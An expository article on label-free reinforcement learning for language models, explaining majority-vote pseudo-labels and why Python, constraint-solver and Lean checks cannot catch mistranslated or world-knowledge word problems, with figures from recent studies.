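# Problem types that code execution and formal proof checking cannot fully check, and what this does to label-free training

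## Label-free training and the checks it uses

Label-free training trains a language model on questions without supplied answers. The model attempts each question several times, a rule scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Some methods compute the score from the model's own outputs, for instance from how often the same answer appears. Others use a tool, such as a Python interpreter that runs a calculation, a solver that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, or a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. These tools are fast and exact, but they work only on problems written in their own language. Someone, in practice usually a model, must first rewrite the problem in that language, and for many problems the rewriting loses part of the content.

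Label-free training attracts interest because experts have to write the answer keys for hard problems, which is expensive. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect reliable answers to become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields.

### Rewards with and without an answer key

Label-free training uses reinforcement learning, which means the model learns from scored attempts. For each question, the model generates a group of complete solutions, each with some reasoning and a final answer. These sampled solutions, which most papers call rollouts, differ because the model picks each next word partly at random.

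Each sampled solution then receives a reward, usually 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward to get that solution's advantage. An update to the model's parameters makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, stress that the algorithm adds up the contributions of many questions, often hundreds, and makes one update from the sum.

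When training uses an answer key, the reward is 1 if the final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and they call the training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Label-free training can keep this method and replace only the reference answer.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known replacement is a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced voting as a way to choose an answer. The method samples many solutions to one question and returns the most common result, without changing the model. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues turned the vote into a training signal and named the method test-time reinforcement learning.

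1. Take a question without its answer and sample N solutions. The main experiments used 64.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and count. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the missing reference answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution whose final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest. This is the majority-vote reward. The reasoning that led to the answer plays no part in it.
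4. Update the model with GRPO. To save computation, the experiments trained on only 32 of the 64 solutions.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which casts fresh votes.

"Test-time" here means that the model trains on the benchmark's own questions, with the answers withheld. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

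A reasonably able model sometimes learns almost as well without an answer key as with one. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained a general seven-billion-parameter model both ways. It scored 73.6 per cent on MATH-500 when trained with a vote among its own solutions and 73.8 per cent when trained with the key. A half-billion-parameter model started at 23.4 per cent, then fell to zero with the vote and rose to 33.8 per cent with the key. The smaller model's groups of solutions often contained no correct answer for the vote to select.

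### When the popular answer is wrong

Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much does she have left? The answer is $8. Suppose a weak model samples ten solutions to this problem, and half of them subtract the price of only one bagel.

| Final answer | Sampled solutions | Reward with the answer key | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| $8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| $18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

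The average majority-vote reward is 0.5, so each $20 solution gets an advantage of +0.5 and each $8 solution gets −0.5. The update makes the mistaken $20 solutions more common and the correct $8 solutions rarer, so $20 wins the next round's vote by a wider margin.

He et al. calculate how fast training can raise p, the share of solutions that give the majority answer. If training ran to its optimum against one fixed vote, the new share would be kp / (kp + 1 − p), where k is a number above 1 that depends on how strongly the algorithm penalises departures from the current model. With k = 2, a share of 50 per cent would rise to 67, 80 and then 89 per cent over three such rounds. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but the share still tends to 100 per cent as long as the majority answer never changes. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

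Drawing more samples does not help when the model itself favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this case from a majority that is wrong by chance. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40 per cent of the time, their bound puts the probability of a wrong majority at 72 per cent or more with 65 samples, and at more than 99 per cent with 257. A larger sample reflects the model's preference more accurately, and here the model prefers the wrong answer. No one can detect the error from the votes alone, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

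Given all this, the method works surprisingly often, partly because a wrong pseudo-label still produces many correct rewards when the wrong answers are scattered. If two of Olivia's ten solutions gave $20 and the other eight gave eight different wrong amounts, those eight would each correctly earn a 0. Zuo and colleagues saw this on AIME 2024. At the start of training, the vote picked the right answer for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. But in the table above, only one reward in ten is correct, because the wrong answers match.

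Wilson and colleagues offer a second explanation, which conflicts with the idea that each question with a wrong majority reinforces its own wrong answer. Since one update sums over many questions, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes also tend to be wrong in unrelated ways, so their effects cancel when summed. On 76 training questions with a wrong majority, the combined update still moved the model towards the correct answer in 82 per cent of cases.

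Errors that follow a common pattern do not cancel out. When the same researchers flipped 20 per cent of correct rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on solution length, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The researchers expect majority voting to fail where many questions lead to the same misconception. A type of problem that a model consistently misreads in the same way would seem to fit that description.

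Even in this favourable setting, training with the answer key raised accuracy more than training with the vote. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a single sampled solution on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with the vote and 26.2 with the key. The accuracy of a 64-solution vote had risen by 2.6 points with the vote and 9.9 with the key. Training on votes mostly taught the model to produce in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting.

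Label-free training looks worse in longer runs. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems and found that the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems first rose and then fell. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse, to about 1,000 steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also reports that training helps early and collapses later. In its experiments, removing a direction shared across problems prevented the collapse, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back. This is consistent with the finding about patterned errors, and it suggests why 20 good steps are weak evidence of how the model will perform at step 1,000.

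### Three outside checks

A model trained on a vote among its own answers supplies both the answers and the standard for judging them. An outside check adds a result that the vote cannot change. For example, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vote but gives extra weight to solutions that a Python run confirms.

**Running a program.** The habit of writing solutions as code predates label-free training. In 2022 two groups proposed nearly the same idea. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, had a model read a problem and write a program, then left the calculation to Python. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, did likewise and reported an average gain of around 12 per cent over reasoning in prose. For Olivia's bagels the program can be this short:

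```
money = 23
spent = 5 * 3
print(money - spent)
```

Writing programs instead of prose reasoning helped largely because the models of the time were poor at arithmetic. When Gao and colleagues replaced numbers in a set of school-level word problems with much larger ones, accuracy fell from 65.6 to 23.1 per cent with prose reasoning, but only from 72.0 to 61.2 per cent with programs. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the prose reasoning was almost identical for the small and large numbers, so the model had set up the problem correctly but made an arithmetic error.

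In both of these methods, the program produces the answer. An executable check also runs a program, but compares its result with an answer the model has already given. If a prose solution ends in $20 and the program prints 8, the check fails.

**Solving constraints.** A Python program lists the steps of a calculation in order, whereas a solver such as Z3, an open-source tool from Microsoft, needs only the conditions the answer must meet and searches for values that satisfy them. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which the conditions are x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and Z3 returns x = 2 and y = 1. A solver can also expose a faulty set of conditions. If the conditions are x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, the solver reports a contradiction because no numbers satisfy both. If they are x = y + 1 and x > 0, many numbers satisfy them, so there is no single answer to report. An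 ordinary program gives no such warning unless it crashes.

Solvers help most when the hard part is finding the steps. On word problems that call for systems of equations, Ye and colleagues measured 69.4 per cent accuracy with a solver and 43.4 per cent with ordinary programs. On the general set those problems came from, the two methods were about level, at 71.8 and 72.7 per cent respectively. The researchers state that the solver guarantees a correct answer only for the constraints the model wrote down. If the model had written x + y = 5 by mistake, Z3 would have returned x = 3 and y = 2, which satisfies the mistaken constraints but does not solve the original problem.

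**Compiling a proof.** Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements together with their proofs. A one-line example:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

A line of Lean can state that a + b equals b + a for all natural numbers to the left of the sign `:=` and give the proof to the right, in this case by citing a theorem from Lean's library. When Lean compiles the line, it runs a formal check that the proof establishes exactly that claim. If the claim were changed to a + b = b + b and the proof stayed the same, compilation would fail. A Python loop could test only finitely many pairs of numbers, but the Lean proof covers all of them. He and colleagues point out that Lean may verify in seconds a proof that takes a mathematician weeks or years to find. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind,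 used this speed to train on millions of problems that software had translated into formal statements.

He and colleagues regard outside checks as the more promising route for long training runs, because a compiler or proof checker does not get weaker as the model gets stronger. They call their experimental support for this preliminary. Their argument is sound for the checking itself, but a model or a person must first translate a problem in ordinary words into code or a formal statement before Python, Z3 or Lean can check it. The translation is faithful if it allows exactly what the original wording was meant to allow. None of the three tools can test this, because they work only from the translation.

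### Agreement between prose and program

Cross-format agreement is a check that needs little compute and no answer key. It compares the answers from two solutions to the same problem, one in words and one in code. For the bagel problem, a solution in words might multiply five bagels by $3 to get $15, then subtract that from $23 to get $8. The program above also gives 8, so the two agree, and both are right. If a subtraction error had led the solution in words to $9, the mismatch would have exposed it.

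A match between a prose answer and a program's answer is informative because the two formats tend to go wrong in different places. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found calculation slips in prose, such as 53 − 35 = 8, and formulation errors in programs, such as dividing when the problem called for a remainder. Across five benchmarks and five main models, one solution of each kind was enough to settle 78.6 per cent of tasks. Stopping the first time any prose answer matched any program answer gave an average accuracy of 85.4 per cent from about four samples, compared with 84.6 per cent for a vote over 40 prose solutions. Stopping when two solutions in the same format agreed did worse.

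In their experiments, the answer after a match was "safe" in over 99 per cent of cases, meaning that it was correct or that the full vote would have been wrong too. This shows that stopping early loses little accuracy, which is a weaker claim than 99 per cent correctness. In rare cases the model misreads the problem in the same way in both formats and gives the same wrong number. The experiments used agreement to choose answers from finished models, not as a training reward, which would give the model an incentive to produce matches.

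The bagel problem suits this kind of check because it consists only of three numbers and two operations, so a program can include everything that makes $8 the right answer. Other problems depend on a fact about the world that the question leaves out, on what a diagram shows, on whether an argument in words is valid, or on whether an assumption is sensible. A model can often write a program for those too, and the program will still print a number. What does label-free training reward when the program cannot express what makes an answer right?

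## Where a computed check stops covering the reasoning

How well a result from Python, Z3 or Lean answers the original question depends on how the question was translated into code, and errors of understanding enter during that translation.

### From the wording to the verdict

Liam hires a car from 3 pm to 9 pm. One hour is free, the first paid hour costs $13, and each hour after that costs twice as much. How much does he pay?

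The problem comes from a set of school-level questions that Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, put to 20 open models. On the ordinary reading Liam pays for five hours, one at $13 and four at $26, which makes $117. In Python:

```
paid = 9 - 3 - 1
later = 13 * 2
print(13 + (paid - 1) * later)
```

Producing and checking that number takes six steps. The model reads the text, works out what situation it describes, chooses a mathematical model of that situation and writes the code. Python then runs the code, and the printed number is compared with another answer.

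| Step | Possible error | Program's result | Does execution reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Overlook the free hour | 143 | No |
| Picture the situation | Count 3 pm to 9 pm as seven hours | 143 | No |
| Choose a model | Double the price again every hour | 403 | No |
| Write the code | Type `13 ** 2` (13 squared) for `13 * 2` | 689 | No |
| Write the code | Misspell a variable's name | Error message | Yes |
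| Execute | Run past the time limit | None | Yes |
| Compare | Take the 9 from "$117 until 9 pm" as the prose answer | 117 | No, a correct answer fails |

A small model called phi-2 made the doubling error when Długosz and her co-authors asked it for an answer in prose. It doubled the price every hour and had reached the forty-sixth paid hour when its output ended, although Liam's hire lasted only six hours. A program that correctly implemented the same reading would have stopped after five paid hours and printed 403 without raising an error.

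Sometimes an absurd result reveals a misreading. Another model in the same experiments calculated that −1 artists remained at a conference and concluded that the question contained an error. But Python prints −1 like any other number, so someone has to think of testing for negative counts.

In optimisation problems, a model writes constraints and a goal for a solver. *SemOPT* (2026) calls an error syntactic if the code fails to run or the solver finds the constraints impossible to satisfy, and semantic if the code runs but returns a value for the wrong problem. Semantic errors can come from misreading the problem, but *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) points out that a model can also formulate the problem correctly and then omit a constraint from the code or report the wrong variable at the end.

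Execution catches a small share of the errors on school problems. Długosz and her co-authors had eight of their models, with roughly two to nine billion parameters, write Python functions for 5,000 variants of 100 questions. With the simpler of two prompts, between 0.5 and 9.5 per cent of a model's functions crashed or returned no usable number. Judging by each model's accuracy, these failures made up only about 2 to 12 per cent of its errors, and the rest came from code that ran cleanly but returned a wrong number.

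These are old, weak models. Better ones make fewer errors of both kinds, but silent errors may make up a larger share of those that remain. *PEARL* (2026) trained a model to write optimisation programs with feedback from execution and a solver. Before training, 66.2 per cent of its failures were programs that did not execute. Afterwards the figure was 14.3 per cent, and the typical failure was a program that ran but was mathematically wrong. The training also repaired some modelling errors, so their larger share of failures does not mean that it created more of them. It reduced crashes faster than modelling errors, as one would expect when the feedback consists largely of crashes.

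### Three conditions for coverage

A computed check covers the reasoning in a problem only if the formal language can express the content that matters, the translation into that language is faithful, and the check applies to the reasoning as well as the final answer. A check can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third.

What a formal translation can express depends on its vocabulary as much as on the power of the formal language. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, use the example "Every student passed some exam." Two translations are acceptable. One uses a relation between a student and an exam, and the other uses a single property, "passed some exam", that a student either has or lacks. The second vocabulary cannot express which exam a student passed, and neither can express grades. If the next step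 of an argument depends on a grade, a check in either vocabulary cannot cover that step.

The formula also does not specify what its words stand for. Brunello and colleagues note that renaming "Cube" to "P1" throughout a formula does not change its logic. A solver treats both versions identically, and only a reader connects the label "Cube" to actual cubes.

In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 papers on translation into formal languages and similarly concluded that these languages usually cannot capture every aspect of a text's meaning, so a translator has to decide which aspects to preserve. They distinguish this standard for when a text and a formula mean the same from the "validation criterion", a computable approximation of the standard that any automatic check uses.

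*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of faithfulness for specifications, which are formal descriptions of what a program should do. A specification allows some pairs of input and output and rules out the rest, and the user who wrote the original text has some set of pairs in mind.

- A specification is sound if every pair it admits is one the user intended.
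- It is complete if it admits every pair the user intended.
- It is correct if it is both, so that the two sets are the same.

In their running example, a program must return the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Counting from 0, the answer for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1, because 0 follows 6. One formula that a model often wrote allows the right position but also allows −1 for every list. It is complete but not sound, so a faulty program that returns −1 for this list would pass. A formula that requires a position where the number drops, and omits the −1 case, is sound but not complete, so it would reject a correct program whenever the list has no drop.

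For a question with one right number, like Liam's, a program that prints 403 both admits an unintended answer and excludes the intended one. These mistakes can occur separately when someone translates conditions instead of a calculation, as with a solver or a proof assistant. A translation that is too loose admits unintended answers, while one that is too strict excludes intended ones.

Loose translations, which allow solutions that the original problem excludes, seem to be the more common kind with solvers. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined programs written by three language models for combinatorial problems, such as scheduling, where the program returned a wrong solution without any error. The solver was reliable, so the paper traces essentially every such failure to the translation from words to formal constraints. With Python and a standard solver library, at least 83.8 per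 cent of each model's wrong solutions broke a condition of the reference version of the problem.

A solver can often decide whether two formulas mean the same thing, but Dai and colleagues stress that it cannot decide whether a formula means what the user intended, because only the user knows the intended set. When the text is ambiguous, they define that set by the reading the user has in mind, which the text may not state.

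Even a faithful translation can leave the reasoning unchecked. Suppose a prose solution counts Liam's hire as seven hours, then subtracts two free hours instead of one. It arrives at five paid hours and $117, which matches the correct program's output because the two mistakes cancel out. Brunello and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests of logical translation. These tests often check only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so wrong formulas can still give the right verdict.

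Lean does better here, but it checks only the steps of the formal proof. A prose argument accompanying the proof may use different steps and contain a gap that the Lean proof does not.

### Comparing translations with each other

No tool has access to the intention, so researchers look for indirect evidence that a translation is faithful. One approach is to translate the formula back into ordinary language. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) illustrates this with five candidate translations of one sentence, which states that after an element is inserted into a Java list at a valid position, the value at that position is the inserted element.

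The compiler rejected a candidate with an extra parenthesis. Test runs showed that another crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object". To check meaning, the researchers had a language model describe each candidate in English and score the description against the original sentence. A candidate that wrongly excluded insertion at the end of the list scored 0.525, below the cut-off of 0.6. The candidate that crashed on null scored a perfect 1.0, the same as the correct one, because both had the same English description.

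When two plausible candidates remain, the system finds a concrete case on which they differ and asks the programmer which result is right. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole procedure raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one dataset. But in the experiments, a program that had the correct translation answered in the programmer's place, and label-free training has neither a programmer nor a correct translation to consult.

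Dai and colleagues do without the programmer. Choosing the specification by vote, the obvious substitute, fails on the list problem in the same way majority-vote rewards can. Of 30 specifications from one model, eight shared the faulty meaning that always allows −1 and only five were correct, so the faulty meaning would outvote the correct one.

Their alternative has the model translate the same text into two artificial languages and accepts a specification only if a solver proves that a version in one language is equivalent to a version in the other. The languages have to differ in structure, because merely renaming the same parts could lead the model to make the same mistake in both. To build the languages, an algorithm cuts ten first attempts at the specification into fragments, which become the vocabulary. For example, "if p then q" might consist of two pieces in one language ("if p then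 …" and "q") and three in the other ("if … then …", "p" and "q"). Both languages can express every first attempt, but never with the same arrangement of pieces. The authors call such languages contrapuntal, after the musical term for independent melodies that fit together.

The researchers tested the method on programming tasks from HumanEval+ and harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter in two modes. They counted a specification as correct if it admitted the outputs of a reference program and rejected the outputs of every faulty variant, a practical stand-in for soundness and completeness. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, 50.4 per cent of accepted specifications were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent for a vote. The advantage was smaller in the other five settings, and in one of them translating back and forth did slightly better,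 at 70.6 per cent against 68.8 per cent. When the researchers kept two languages but dropped the structural requirement, the share of correct specifications fell by a relative 15 per cent.

The method gains reliability by accepting no specification for most tasks. It accepted one for 29.8 per cent of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73.3 and 48.8 per cent. Most of the difference must come from wrong specifications that voting accepted, because the model's first attempts included a correct one for only 39.2 and 13.0 per cent of tasks.

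Dai and colleagues also measured directly how often errors coincide, by counting how many pairs of wrong specifications had the same wrong meaning. On HumanEval+, 25.2 per cent of pairs matched when both specifications were in the same language, and 21.9 per cent when they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the harder set, the rate fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. Changing the language therefore reduced shared errors by nearly half on LiveCodeBench, but by much less on HumanEval+.

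In 38.9 per cent of its 216 failures, the method accepted a wrong specification. In most of these cases, all the first attempts were wrong, and they clustered around fewer wrong meanings than usual. The algorithm builds both languages from those attempts, so a misunderstanding they all share ends up in both vocabularies.

One HumanEval+ task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The task description does not specify the result when the first word is empty. When asked directly, the model mostly answered "true" for this case, which matches the benchmark. All ten specifications in one artificial language also required "true", but eight of ten in the other required "false". Each language alone gave a clear majority, so only the conflict between them revealed that the description leaves the case open and a person has to settle it.

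### Why agreement between prose and code can mislead

Prose and Python differ more than two logical notations do, and cross-format agreement relies on that difference. How useful the agreement is as a check depends on which steps the two solutions share.

Suppose a model reads a problem correctly 80 per cent of the time and, given a reading, carries out the remaining steps correctly 90 per cent of the time in either format. A single solution is then right 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time. Suppose also that all wrong readings lead to the same wrong answer, and that slips in the two formats never produce matching numbers.

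If the solutions in both formats start from the same reading of the problem, they agree whenever neither contains a later error, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. That reading is right in 80 per cent of those cases, so 80 per cent of agreeing answers are right.

If the model reads the problem afresh for each format, and each reading independently has a 0.8 chance of being right, both readings are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. In the remaining cases one is right and one is wrong, and the answers differ. When the answers agree, they are therefore right 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent, of the time.

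| | One shared reading | Shared half the time | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formats agree | 81% | 68% | 55% |
| An agreed answer is right | 80% | 86% | 94% |
| Problems that end in agreement on a wrong answer | 16% | 10% | 3% |

In the middle row, the 90 per cent does not affect the share of agreed answers that are right, because the formats agree only when both avoid slips, whichever reading they follow. If the model became 99 per cent reliable after the reading, formats that shared a reading would agree on 98 per cent of problems, and 80 per cent of the agreed answers would still be right. Agreement would then add almost nothing to a single solution.

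Assuming one common wrong answer understates how well independent readings do. If misreadings split evenly between two wrong answers, the 94 per cent rises to 97. The split makes no difference with a shared reading, because both formats carry the same misreading to the same wrong answer. The assumption can be realistic, though. In Liam's problem, forgetting the free hour and miscounting the hours both give $143.

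Measurements so far only partly show which column describes real models, and they concern finished models, not label-free training. Within a single format, agreement can be very weak evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. GPQA offers four options per question, which makes matching wrong answers more likely than on a problem with an open numerical answer, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a strong model.

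Saparkhan and colleagues report a "safe" rate for checking prose against code, but it is not a rate of correct answers, so it does not show how often the two agree on a wrong one. Their other figures give a rough lower bound on how often the method stops early on a wrong answer. On FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, their fastest method stopped after an average of 3.9 samples out of a possible 40 and got 71.9 per cent of questions right. At most about 5 per cent of questions can have used all 40 samples, or the average would have been higher. So at least 23 per cent stopped early on an answer marked wrong, either because prose and code matched or because one answer was far ahead of the others.

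The wrong matches that Saparkhan and colleagues inspected resemble the first column of the table. Prose and code both treated the year a company broke even as its first profitable year, or both took a yearly pay rise for a single one. The calculation was correct in both formats. The researchers observe that drawing the full set of samples usually fails on these problems too, and conclude that extra samples mostly correct slips, not misinterpretations.

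*VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) checks programs written for optimisation problems by asking a language model many small questions about a candidate program and comparing its answers with the solver's. In one example, the program should have limited a timber store to 200,000 units but divided that limit by 10,000, leaving a limit of 20. The solver ruled out a stock of 21 units, while the language model, working from the problem's text, accepted it, and the mismatch exposed the error. Other questions give the model every value in a solution except one, such as the total profit, and ask it to work out the missing value.

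Programs that passed every such test were right 91.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 78.5 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, averaged over four benchmarks. Without that filter, the system's accuracy was 65.5 per cent with GPT-4o and 72.8 per cent with R1. R1's lower average among passing programs may reflect a small sample, since one benchmark seems to have contributed only three such programs, two of them right. On the largest benchmark, passing programs were right 92.7 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 95.7 per cent with R1. Only about a third of GPT-4o's correct programs and a quarter of R1's passed every test.

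The wrong programs that passed came mostly from a shared misreading. In a shift-scheduling problem, for instance, the program and the language model's own reasoning both misunderstood what "start time" meant. Abdul Rahman and colleagues identify a second gap, which more questions of the same kind would not close. The solver generates its questions from the candidate program, so they concern only what the program contains. If a program for Liam's hire has no free hour, the solver will not generate a question about one.

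## Word problems that need knowledge of the world

Steve has four planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many planks of 1 metre can he saw from them? The planks measure 10 metres in total, which suggests ten. But each one yields two whole metres and a half-metre offcut, and Steve cannot turn two offcuts into a plank, so he gets eight. Python will do either calculation:

```
count = 4
size = 2.5
print(int(count * size))
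print(count * int(size))
```

The third line prints 10, the fourth prints 8, and neither raises an error. Now suppose Steve has four 2.5-litre containers of water and wants to fill 1-litre bottles. The numbers are the same, but now 10 is right, because the leftover half-litres from two containers fill one bottle. Whoever writes the program has to know that leftover water can be combined but leftover pieces of plank cannot, because neither fact is in the question.

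A prose solution that divides the total length also reaches ten, so cross-format agreement would accept the shared misreading.

### Standard and problematic problems

Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, use the planks and the water to explain a distinction from research on mathematics teaching. In a standard problem, such as Olivia's bagels, a simple calculation with the given numbers gives the right answer. In a problematic one, the solver has to consider the real situation to work out which calculation applies. If four grandchildren share 18 balloons equally, each gets four, not 4.5, because half a balloon is useless. If Sven's record for 50 metres of breaststroke is 54 seconds, he will almost certainly need more than four times that for 200 metres.

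Teachers want pupils to picture the situation before choosing the mathematics. A common shortcut is to go straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation, which usually works on standard problems. The best-known demonstration of its limits is a question with no answer: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" In a French study from 1980, 78 per cent of first- and second-graders answered with a calculation such as 26 + 10 = 36. They may have known that this was absurd but calculated anyway, because pupils learn that they are expected to answer school problems with a number.

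### What the 2025 evaluation found

Researchers have mostly tested language models on standard problems. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 146 used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and 64 used SVAMP, a set of one- and two-step problems. Some studies used both.

The researchers then ran their own test on 287 problems. They drew 100 at random from each of those two collections, took 48 from research on mathematics teaching (including questions from the international PISA tests and new variants of them), and added 39 classical problems from studies of whether pupils make sense of what they calculate. Five OpenAI models each attempted every problem five times. The first author classified all 7,175 answers by hand, and a second rater classified 8 per cent of them and mostly agreed. The table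 gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

| Model | Classical problems | Mathematics teaching | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| o3 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.8 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.9 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 78.6 |

The criteria for an acceptable answer depended on the kind of problem. An answer to the planks problem had to take the real situation into account, while an answer to the captain's age problem had to decline the question or repair it sensibly. Reading whole answers mattered because some contained a warning that the final number did not reflect. GPT-4.1, for instance, calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, added a comment that this was unusual, and continued.

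The models gave only one correct answer, from GPT-5, in 25 attempts at a classical problem. The problem asks how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope a man must tie together to stretch a rope between two poles 12 metres apart. Division gives exactly eight, which leaves no rope for the knots. If GPT-5's other four attempts all gave eight, a majority vote would reward those four and not the correct one, and a program that divides 12 by 1.5 would also give eight.

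The researchers had expected all 100 SVAMP problems in the sample to be standard, but they judged nine to be nonsensical because they lacked information or described an impossible situation. Another 17 were solvable but weird, as are some GSM8K problems, including one about the last 27 unicorns. Since o3 solved every standard problem on every attempt, all 42 of its unacceptable answers on SVAMP must have come from these 26 nonsensical or weird problems. SVAMP's answer key has a number for every problem, so a model that rightly declined a nonsensical one would be marked wrong. Checking against an answer key can therefore miss that a problem makes no sense, just as running a program can.

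### Do models make sense of word problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that a language model never builds a picture of the situation in a word problem. They argue that it predicts one piece of text after another, and so translates the wording directly into a solution, like a pupil who takes the same shortcut.

The researchers' own figures fit this explanation poorly. On problems like the planks, which need knowledge of the world, GPT-3.5-turbo took the real situation into account in 47 per cent of answers and o3 in 85 per cent. Both models generate text in the way the researchers describe, so that mechanism cannot explain why o3 did so much better. The classical problems have also been in print for decades and may have appeared in the training data, which could have raised the scores. The researchers wrote new variants of the PISA questions but not of these problems. The prompt could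 have lowered the scores, because it told each model that it was solving a mathematical word problem, which encourages the classroom habit of answering with a number.

The nonsensical problems give the claim better support. Even o3 calculated an answer to 29 per cent of them without comment. Models mostly declined when the question plainly had nothing to do with the numbers, as in the captain problem, and did worse when the question seemed to contain everything needed for a calculation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives a similar example. A model was asked for a total in dollars with no price in the text, and it replied that it could not determine the total. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. This example is weaker than it looks because the question began "Given that", so a reader could fairly take the price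 as an assumption. Still, a missing number seems easier to notice than a calculation that is possible but wrong, and the planks problem has no missing number.

All five models in that evaluation are now old. Newer models have been tested on SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. In November 2025, the leaderboard accompanying SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed GPT-5 at 56.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4 per cent. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5 per cent, according to Tabbit, a website that summarised the leaderboard. People averaged 83.7 per cent, though only nine took part. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the standard prompt tells the model to pick the most realistic answer, which is a useful hint that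 pupils don't get with the planks problem.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 does not include the hint: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive there to wash my car? For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Opper AI asked each model ten times, and only five models chose driving every time. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5 per cent chose driving. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still recommended walking.

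A model can also answer such a question correctly by luck. A model that always recommends driving gets the car wash right without considering the car, just as a model that always rounds each item down gets the planks right and the water wrong. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that a person can carry. They counted how often each model chose the more cautious option when the hidden condition applied and when it did not.

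| | Condition applies | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

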